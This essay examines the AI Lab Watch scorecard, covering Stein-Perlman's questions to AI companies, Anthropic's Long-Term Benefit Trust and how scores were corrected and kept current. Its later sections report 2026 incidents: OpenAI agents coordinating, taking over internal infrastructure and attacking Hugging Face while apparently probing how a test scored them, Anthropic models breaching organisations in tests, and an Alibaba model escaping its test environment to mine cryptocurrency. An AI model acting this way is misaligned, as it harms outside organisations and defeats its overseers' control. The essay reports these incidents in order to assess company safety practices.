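On 30 April 2024, the day he launched the first scorecard, Stein-Perlman published a post called *Questions for labs*. He had sent questions to some of the companies about a week earlier, but he failed to reach Microsoft and got almost no response from the rest. One person replied in a personal capacity but didn't answer any of the questions, so Stein-Perlman put most of them online with slight edits.

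### What he asked

Stein-Perlman asked many of the questions simply because he could find no public account of some safety practice and wanted the company to explain what it did. Other questions implied criticism. He thought it was "pretty uncool" when a company broke a commitment, left one ambiguous, or took credit for something when outsiders couldn't tell whether it deserved any.

He asked Meta whether there was any level of risk or capability at which it would stop releasing model weights. He asked Microsoft how it measured its models' capabilities and what thresholds it used. OpenAI had announced new governance guidelines and a whistleblower hotline, and he wanted the details. He asked what DeepMind's safety councils had the power to do, and whether Google could overrule DeepMind when it mattered.

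Anthropic faced questions about its internal governance and past promises. After Claude 3 launched, people disagreed about whether the company had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Stein-Perlman asked whether Anthropic still considered itself bound by any such promise.

A reader objected to a question about what Anthropic owed its investors, arguing that it would be a terrible idea to answer in writing without a lot of help from the legal department. The reader also asked how long the companies had to respond. Stein-Perlman said they had a week. He added that he hadn't tried hard to get answers, wouldn't have expected a reply even if he had waited longer, and wasn't trying to shame anyone for staying silent. He also hoped that the answers to such basic questions were already written down somewhere.

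A company could send a link to an existing document within a week, but its lawyers probably couldn't agree on a new statement about its duties to shareholders in that time. The companies' silence is therefore weak evidence about them. The list is more useful as a record of what a diligent outsider couldn't find out in April 2024.

### Three more points for Anthropic

After the post went up, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic sent feedback and corrections, including two facts that had not been public.

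The first concerned how often Anthropic tested its models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned evaluation only "during model training and fine-tuning", so read literally, it allowed the company to stop testing a model after release. Hatfield-Dodds said this was a drafting error, and that Anthropic meant to keep testing every three months during deployment, had been doing so all along, and had corrected the wording for the next version.

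The second was about employees who were worried about safety. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to let staff and outsiders raise concerns with the board and others, anonymously if they wished. Anthropic had promised a policy for reporting violations of its framework. Hatfield-Dodds said the company had recently formalised this policy, that the policy met the criteria, and that the next version of the framework would describe it.

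Stein-Perlman published both facts in a comment and changed parts of the site, which raised Anthropic's score from 45% to 48%. Most of his questions for the company remained open, and no other company had sent him substantive corrections.

Anthropic later announced that employees could report concerns anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the framework. Stein-Perlman was glad, but he wanted more details and couldn't see why the company would withhold them unless they were weak. An Anthropic employee replied that a formal document mattered less than whether the company followed it, and that preparing internal documents for release took a lot of time. Stein-Perlman also still couldn't tell whether the three-month rule for tests applied during training or only afterwards. He included the question in another list he published that August, but admitted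 he hadn't tried hard to find the answer.

This way of correcting scores favours companies that talk to the grader. Suppose two companies have the same unpublished reporting policy and both score 45%. If an employee of only one describes the policy to the grader, that company rises to 48%, and the three-point gap comes from answering the grader's messages rather than from a better policy.

Employees are much more likely to complain about a score that is too low than one that is too high, so their corrections will mostly raise scores. Outsiders could argue for lower scores, but they rarely know about a company's unpublished failings.

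Rewarding disclosure can be reasonable, since one purpose of asking companies questions is to get answers. Other companies were also free to write in, and a DeepMind researcher corrected one of Stein-Perlman's blog posts that year. But he had better access to some companies than others. In *Asks for Anthropic* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), he said he wrote requests for Anthropic because it was the company most likely to listen to him. He also thought it was the best frontier developer on safety, and that a list of requests for any other company would have been much longer.

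An overall percentage doesn't show whether a company lacks a safeguard or hasn't disclosed it. Marking unanswered questions separately would have shown the difference, including how many points Microsoft lost because it hadn't disclosed information.

### Could investors overrule the trust?

Anthropic's closeness to the project also brought the company more scrutiny. In a note to his questions, Stein-Perlman complained that his friends gave Anthropic far more credit for its Long-Term Benefit Trust than public information justified. He spent much of the next few months trying to find out what the trust could do.

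Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The trust held a special class of stock that let it choose and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and eventually a majority. Directors chosen this way were meant to be freer to put safety ahead of profit.

On 27 May 2024, Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic's shareholders might be able to remove the trust's powers. He relied heavily on *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by the company's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023). They wrote that a "supermajority" of stockholders could change the trust's powers, but did not say how large it had to be. Amazon and Google had invested billions and might hold a large fraction of the shares. Even if investors never used this power, the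 trustees might avoid angering them in case they did.

He also worried about the lawyers' statement that Anthropic and some long-standing shareholders could "enforce" the trust, which sounded to him like another way to control it. And Anthropic hadn't said whether the trust had elected a director, which it was due to do in autumn 2023.

Stein-Perlman could think of almost no reason to hide the details except that they would make Anthropic look bad. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested instead that the trust might be so strong that publicity would frighten investors, who had just watched OpenAI's board dismiss its chief executive. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic sometimes boasted about the trust's independence and even about some investors disliking it. Another commenter expected the major investors to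 know the details already. Fear of alarming investors therefore seems an unlikely reason for the secrecy, though Anthropic could have had more ordinary reasons for keeping a legal agreement private.

Another commenter agreed with much of the post but thought "powerless" was a huge overstatement, because an institution can have real powers even if law and politics constrain them. The commenter would call the trust powerless only if investors could easily stop it from doing its main job, for example with a simple majority vote, and put the chance of that below 5%. Stein-Perlman thought the public evidence was consistent with investors holding "an axe over the Trust", and that this justified the "maybe" in his title.

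#### Anthropic's announcement

Stein-Perlman raised his concerns with people at Anthropic before publishing them. After the post, Hatfield-Dodds told him that he expected the company to publish more about its governance.

Two days later, Anthropic announced that the trust had elected its first director, Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent. One commenter was about 75% confident that the company had timed the announcement to save face after the post. Stein-Perlman bet that the timing was a coincidence or a response to internal pressure. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* came out the next day, so a planned publicity effort is at least as plausible an explanation.

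TIME had interviewed Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, and seen the company's incorporation documents. The trust could elect one of the five directors at the time, and would be able to elect two from July and three from November. This was well ahead of the 2027 date Stein-Perlman had quoted, because Anthropic had raised money faster than its schedule required. Stein-Perlman found this encouraging, and stopped caring about the funding milestones he had asked the company to disclose.

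Stein-Perlman first inferred from an article that four of the original five trustees were still serving, then added a correction after learning that Jason Matheny had left months earlier. Paul Christiano had also left. Stein-Perlman considered them the trust's two AI safety experts, and nobody had replaced either of them.

#### The certificate of incorporation

In June, Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document, from the State of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) quotes the votes that shareholders would need to change the provisions on the trust. They could use either of two routes:

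| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes, all of which must pass | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| One combined vote | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |

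Series A stock dates from an early funding round, and investors usually hold preferred stock. The trust's own shares don't count in the combined vote.

To change these provisions, outside investors needed the founders' agreement under the first route and an overwhelming majority under the second. From November 2025, anyone holding more than 15% of the votes could block such a change. The commenter who disliked the word "powerless" was therefore right that a simple majority of all shareholders wouldn't be enough.

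At least 75% of the board also had to agree, which means four of five directors. Once the trust had elected three directors, the other two would need votes from at least two of the trust's choices. Stein-Perlman thought this would give the trust "tons of independence", but only from changes to the certificate. He still hadn't seen the separate Trust Agreement, which might contain other ways to control the trustees.

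The thresholds also make the founders more important than in the original argument. Stein-Perlman had mostly worried about profit-seeking investors, but founders who turned against the trust could have given those investors the votes they needed for the first route.

The certificate slightly weakens his accusation of secrecy. He wrote in May that nobody could assess the trust without knowing the thresholds, but the state had the certificate, which contains many of them. The certificate left some questions open, though, and Anthropic could have made the thresholds easier to find by publishing them itself.

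Stein-Perlman became less worried as he learned more. An independent person told him that the strange clause about enforcing the trust was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. A commenter on the forum had given a similar explanation. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees misbehave, but a trust set up for a purpose has none, so someone else needs that right. Stein-Perlman welcomed the news but hadn't verified it.

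He also tried to work out who held how many votes, but this wasn't really possible from public information, partly because some shares in the same funding round had votes and others didn't. Still, he tentatively concluded that the voting thresholds were "super reasonable". He now wanted Anthropic to promise to announce major changes to the trust promptly, and to either publish the Trust Agreement or let someone he trusted read it and report any big concerns.

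#### The trust in 2026

Two years later, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that described Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

Anthropic then filed to sell shares to the public. Under the plan in its prospectus, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The seven founders get 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, leaving 49.9% for all public shareholders together, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the founders' extra votes also count in electing the directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

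If a vote to change the trust counts as a general shareholder matter, Amazon and Google couldn't win it against the founders. That would resolve most of Stein-Perlman's original worry. But although the trustees have the formal power to choose directors, they might not use it against the founders, and the directors they choose might not stop a profitable release.

None of this had a clear effect on Anthropic's grade. Neither of the 2024 posts mentions a score, and the second scorecard dropped internal governance as a category. Willison (2026) found the copies of the documents that Stein-Perlman had shared and used them to trace how Anthropic's stated purpose changed from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in 2021 to humanity's long-term benefit.

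### Anthropic answers in public

In August 2024, Stein-Perlman sent Hatfield-Dodds a list of things he thought Anthropic should do, and he published a slightly longer version two weeks later. In it, he asked the company to let outside groups test its models properly before release, to publish information about security incidents, and to release everyone from non-disparagement agreements. He also repeated his requests about the trust.

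He wrote that the list was originally meant more for his "help labs improve project" than for his "hold labs accountable crusade". The two roles can conflict. A company may speak more freely to an adviser than to someone who grades it publicly, and a grader who has spent months advising a company may find it harder to give it a low grade.

Hatfield-Dodds had shared the list with some colleagues, and he replied publicly under *Asks for Anthropic*, though not point by point. He thought many of the requests were impossible to carry out, and that others were for more of something, with nothing to show that a better trade-off existed. For example, he said there were no established auditors or auditing standards for AI safety. He asked how Anthropic would choose between organisations if dozens applied, and who would decide what they could say about the results.

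These are real difficulties, but the list had named METR and the British and American government institutes as examples. Anthropic could have started with those three before working out how to work with dozens of testers.

Hatfield-Dodds said that any change to the trust would require an update to the Responsible Scaling Policy. This partly met the request for prompt announcements, assuming Anthropic published its updates promptly, but it didn't meet the request for the Trust Agreement.

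He also explained why employees rarely answer critics. He routinely showed his comments to several colleagues before posting, and often rewrote them. An employee must not reveal anything confidential, even indirectly, and people may treat a slip of memory as a lie. He found the AI safety community the most hostile and least charitable environment he spent time in, because of a loud minority.

One reader was sympathetic but thought Anthropic as an institution still owed the public a much clearer account of how it would handle a dangerous model. The reader had criticised the company several times and been told that things wouldn't seem so bad to someone who knew what was happening behind the scenes. An outsider can't check a reply like that, so a grader shouldn't give credit for it. The facts Hatfield-Dodds had supplied in the spring were better evidence, because Stein-Perlman could attribute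 them to a named person and readers could compare them with the next version of the policy.

Two and a half days after publishing the list, Stein-Perlman added a note at the top saying that he still thought the requests were fine, but that publishing them had been "a poor use of everyone's attention". He later marked at least one request as done, the one for a bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding flaws in a model.

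### Answering readers

Stein-Perlman was usually quick to admit mistakes. He accepted that his deployment criteria treated open weights badly, and asked for suggestions. When a reader proposed questions about the companies' lobbying, he first replied that lobbying was complicated and that he didn't see what listing them would achieve. He later called this reply misleading and said it had partly answered a point the reader hadn't made. He then added that he now believed OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had privately lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act.

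Stein-Perlman didn't accept every suggestion. Many people disliked the word "lab", and one commenter suggested alternative names for the site, including "AI Behemoth Watch" and "AI Juggernaut Watch". Stein-Perlman agreed that "company" would be more accurate for most readers, but thought words like "juggernaut" would be misleading.

He handled Hendrycks's long critique less well. He waited for readers to ask for a full defence, which saved him work, but reader demand is a poor test of whether a factual dispute needs an answer. Readers had no way to find out which of Hendrycks's claims he rejected.

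Other comments got no visible answer, including the one about cutting OpenAI's alignment program score to zero after the Superalignment team ended. There is no public record of whether Stein-Perlman changed the score, and the question became moot when he replaced the first scorecard.

Another reader returned to the site and complained that it still had no personal information about its author, no credentials and no strong reason to trust it. The reader wanted this fixed as soon as possible. That complaint has no visible reply either. On the later front page, Stein-Perlman introduces himself by name and says what he is worried about, but he doesn't explain why he is qualified to grade the companies.

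Credentials matter less when a grader links to sources that anyone can read than when the sources take special training to understand. Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't have the background to search Anthropic's certificate thoroughly for loopholes, and he asked someone who knew corporate law to read it too. The enforcement clause that worried him in May was apparently routine. Showing the post to a trust lawyer before publishing it might have prevented that false alarm, though a biography on the site wouldn't have.

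### Notice, reply and a record of changes

AI Lab Watch gave companies some warning of what it planned to publish and some chance to respond, but it kept very little record of what it changed afterwards. A company needs all three to get a fair hearing from someone who grades it in public.

Most companies received questions a week before the launch, and Anthropic heard about the trust concerns and the August requests in advance. But Stein-Perlman describes sending questions, not draft scores. A company can answer a general question about its whistleblower policy without realising the policy is about to lose it points. An employee who saw a draft score and the evidence behind it could have pointed out the exact mistake.

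Anyone could reply by commenting or writing to Stein-Perlman, and he was willing to change scores, but it was hard to get anyone to speak for a company. One participant in the discussion of the trust had often asked people at Anthropic to clarify its commitments, and said they always replied that they couldn't. Hatfield-Dodds's help therefore depended on one employee's willingness to spend time on it. A formal invitation to each company, with a named contact and a few weeks to answer, would have given DeepMind and Microsoft a more equal chance to respond, but it would also have been a lot of work for one unpaid person.

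AI Lab Watch had no public log of score changes. Stein-Perlman reported the increase from 45% to 48% in brackets at the end of a comment, without saying how many points came from each correction. His blog archive lists twelve posts between 27 May 2024 and 9 June 2025. In one, he announced that he had replaced the whole scorecard, but none of them records changes to individual scores.

He often marked corrections to his posts and comments with "Edit" or "Update", which worked well. An unmarked edit caused confusion in the discussion of the trust, when a commenter added a few words to a comment after someone had reacted to it. That person assumed they had missed the words the first time, until the commenter apologised for not leaving a note.

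When a score changes without a note, someone who remembers 45% and now sees 48% can't tell whether the company improved or the grader corrected a mistake. A log would have needed only the date, the criterion, the old and new scores, and a sentence about the evidence. Stein-Perlman had most of this information when he made each change, so recording it then would have been far easier than reconstructing it later.

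## Keeping the scores current, and using them after the work stopped

When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, he said he planned to keep it up to date whether or not he found an institution to host it. In the same post, he said he might mostly drop the project. He could have done both for a month or two, but after that the scorecard would have gone out of date without regular work, because the companies keep releasing models and rewriting their policies.

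### What makes a score go out of date

A new or rewritten safety framework is the most obvious reason to grade a company again. The grader has to reread all of it, because a company can remove something without announcing the change. For example, the final version of xAI's framework left out the thresholds for cyber tests that were in the draft.

A model release usually comes with a system card, which gives the grader new evidence about testing. The release can also change which safeguards the company ought to have in place, since Stein-Perlman tied misuse safeguards to what a model could do. A company with no filters against biological misuse deserves some credit if its model is too weak to help anyone make a weapon and it has a good plan for adding filters later. If it then releases a much stronger model and still has no filters, its score should fall.

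Departures are harder to grade, partly because outsiders often hear about them late. Five days after the first scorecard came out, Hendrycks commented on the launch post that Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, had pushed for the team's computing power "back when he was there". Another commenter asked whether Sutskever had left the team. OpenAI announced his departure from the company later that month.

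A grader can learn from an incident how a safeguard worked when something went wrong. But a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so the number of incidents alone is a bad measure of safety.

Missed deadlines are the easiest thing for a grader to overlook. When xAI failed to publish its updated policy in May 2025, there was no document or announcement to alert graders. A grader can only catch a missed deadline by keeping a list of what companies have promised and when it is due.

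### How one person kept up

Stein-Perlman wrote about at least eight relevant events between the launch and the second scorecard. His forum posts covered DeepMind's framework and the companies' new promises at the Seoul summit (both May 2024), Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), OpenAI's o1 (September), Anthropic's rewritten framework (October), OpenAI's o3 (December) and Meta's first framework (February 2025). His newsletter also covered OpenAI's rewritten framework (April 2025). He often wrote very quickly after the news, posting about o1 and o3 on the days OpenAI announced them.

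Writing a post about an event is much less work than rescoring a company, though. He could limit a post to what seemed most important, but rescoring a company properly would have meant reviewing every criterion the event affected and checking that he was treating other companies the same way. It isn't clear how many of the eight events changed a score. The only change to an overall score that he is known to have reported that year came from an Anthropic employee's feedback.

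The newsletter also published nothing for five and a half months, between 4 November 2024 and 18 April 2025. He was still following the companies and wrote forum posts about o3 and Meta's framework during that time, but anyone relying on the newsletter would have missed those posts.

At launch, he had considered adding more companies, categories and criteria, but expected that improving the presentation would matter more. Upkeep was another good reason not to expand. With seven companies and seven categories, the second scorecard had 49 cells. An eighth company would have added seven more, each with its own criteria, and all seven would have needed rechecking whenever that company did something new.

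Starting again in May 2025, rather than patching the first scorecard, let Stein-Perlman judge all seven companies by one standard at roughly the same time. A scorecard patched for a year becomes uneven, because companies that are often in the news get new grades based on what the grader has learned since, while quiet ones keep their grades from the year before. Patching would probably have been less work, though, and it would have kept the scores comparable with those from 2024. I think starting again was the right choice for readers who wanted to compare companies with each other, but not for anyone who wanted to know whether a particular company was improving.

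He took on more maintenance at the same time, and in the months before he stopped he was maintaining two sites as well as the resource pages and a newsletter. In the AI Lab Watch newsletter, he said he expected to add a lot of content in June to his companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, which needed a new page whenever a company released an important model. That July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can use a web browser and other tools to carry out tasks. Stein-Perlman read the system card and had added a page by the following week, according to the newsletter issue that Reletter excerpts. In another issue from that summer, he argued that companies' published plans for protecting the weights of powerful models fell far short of what was needed.

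### What the date on the site meant

The second scorecard included the date on which its scores were current. This simple practice makes the grades much more useful now, because readers know which evidence Stein-Perlman could have seen. For example, he could not have taken account of anything a company did in October 2025.

At least 11 of the 49 cells changed in the nine weeks between the July and September copies, but the totals barely moved, partly because gains and losses cancelled out.

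Because the whole table has a single date, readers also can't be sure how recently he had checked each cell. None of the 21 cells for extreme security, risk information sharing and planning changed over those nine weeks. In that time, xAI published a safety framework and its first model card, but its score for risk information sharing stayed at 28%. Stein-Perlman may have read both documents and decided that 28% was still right, or he may not have gone back to that category.

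### The end of maintenance

In September 2025, less than four months after publishing the second scorecard, Stein-Perlman added a notice to the front page saying he was no longer maintaining the site. He wrote, "I may return or hand it off to someone else in the future."

He seems to have stopped within about two weeks of his last update, so the final scores were up to date when he froze them. Many small websites end with some parts updated and others neglected, and later readers can't tell which are current.

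Stein-Perlman gave no reason in the notice or in his profiles on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and he doesn't name a successor in either profile. On LessWrong, he described his work in September 2026 as "Prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy", meaning research into which donations would do the most good for the long-term future. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he says he is researching donation opportunities. Both profiles list AI Lab Watch as past work.

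His forum posts changed in the same direction. He was still interested in AI safety, but he was now advising donors instead of grading companies. After August 2025, he posted about how political donations can affect a person's career and about tax rules for year-end giving. In a note for Giving Tuesday, he recommended donating to the congressional campaigns of Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. Wiener had written SB 1047, the California bill that Hendrycks wanted the scorecard to cover. Stein-Perlman also listed METR among the charities that could use more money.

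Automatic labels don't reliably show whether a project like this is still running. In June 2026, Reletter still described the newsletter as active and weekly, although its last issue had come out nine months earlier.

### What a rater would have to add

The examples below are developments since the last update that are relevant to three of Stein-Perlman's seven categories. They aren't enough to produce new scores, because a rater would have to check every company against all the criteria in each category.

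#### Planning

Anthropic's final score for planning was 14%. In February 2026, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around two new kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. It also dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

One of these changes could raise Anthropic's planning score, and the other could lower it. Stein-Perlman was asking for something like a roadmap, if it covers what the company will do should dangerous capabilities arrive soon. The pause addressed the same question, but the company has weakened it. Planning has only 6% of the weight, so even a 50-point change in that score would move Anthropic's overall score by just 3 points.

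#### Scheming risk prevention

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, OpenAI later revealed that its agents had coordinated with each other and taken over some of the company's internal infrastructure weeks before the attack.

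Like OpenAI, Anthropic disclosed an incident: on 30 July it said its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

The takeover inside OpenAI is especially relevant because internal deployment was one of Stein-Perlman's main concerns. A rater would want to know when OpenAI noticed the takeover, because stopping the agents then might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

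It is less clear that the agents were scheming, because scheming implies a bid for power and METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scoring them. But a company that can't stop agents with such a modest aim is probably not ready for models that seek power and try to hide it. The incident would count against OpenAI's preparation even if nobody called it scheming.

#### Risk information sharing

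OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let outside investigators examine part of the incident. Stein-Perlman asked companies to disclose incidents, so this should earn some credit. A rater would also have to consider how much of the disclosure was voluntary, since Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

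People on LessWrong disagreed about how good the disclosure was. One comment on Stein-Perlman's profile page, which shows remarks by him and by others, says that the outside team was much too small and its task far too narrow. The investigators could look only at activity from 7 to 13 July and answer only seven set questions. They had no access to the model responsible for 95% of the activity, and they had to use one of the AI models that had misbehaved to read the transcripts.

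Another comment on the page, posted on behalf of an unnamed friend, compares OpenAI's disclosure with how the Chinese company Alibaba handled a smaller incident. One of Alibaba's models had allegedly broken out of its test environment and started mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba described this in a few sentences in the middle of a long research paper. When the public noticed, the company posted a reassuring message that contradicted the paper and never shared more.

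Both comments can be right. OpenAI disclosed far more than Alibaba and still kept its investigators from asking some of the most important questions, such as whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. A percentage could reflect this if the criteria separated reporting an incident from giving outsiders enough access to check the report. The criteria would also need to avoid rewarding companies for having something to report, or a developer whose agents attacked another company could score better on information sharing than one whose agents never did.

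### How quickly a ranking ages

The Future of Life Institute kept publishing its index after Stein-Perlman stopped, and the changes between editions give some idea of how long a ranking stays accurate. Between the previous edition and the Summer 2026 edition, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The top three had kept the same order since summer 2025.

In AI Lab Watch's final scores, Anthropic was almost eight points ahead of DeepMind, but less than three points separated Meta, xAI and Microsoft. When companies are that close, a small gain in one category can change their order, as it did when xAI passed Microsoft. Meta finished just ahead of xAI, but it would be unwise to assume that the two are still that close.

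A company can also fall in rank because others improved. To find out why xAI fell, a reader would have to compare the institute's grades, and its reasons for them, in both editions.

### Citing an old score

Someone who wants to use a grade from AI Lab Watch now can do it in four steps.

1. Give the date of the scores, which for the final version is 15 September 2025. It also helps to say which stored copy the number came from, because they don't all agree. In a copy of the front page on an unrelated web domain, which includes the closing notice, Microsoft has 13% for boosting safety research and xAI has 1% for misuse prevention, while the September figures given earlier are 15% and 0%. The differences are worth less than 0.3 points in either company's total, but they would confuse anyone checking a quotation.

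2. Say whether the score comes from the first scorecard or the second, and don't compare scores across the two.

3. Quote the cell and the reasons for it instead of the total. If a stored copy doesn't include the reasons, the category's description at least shows what Stein-Perlman was asking for.

4. Look for later evidence, starting with the company's current safety framework, its latest system card and any incident reports. Report what you find next to the old score, but don't adjust the score yourself, because readers would then take your judgment for Stein-Perlman's.

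For example, a writer could say that on 15 September 2025, AI Lab Watch's second scorecard gave OpenAI 3% for preventing risks from scheming, a category that covers catching models that work against safety measures inside the company. The writer could then add that in 2026, OpenAI's agents took over some of its internal infrastructure and then attacked Hugging Face. The dates would show readers that the grade came first, so Stein-Perlman wasn't grading OpenAI's response to the attack.
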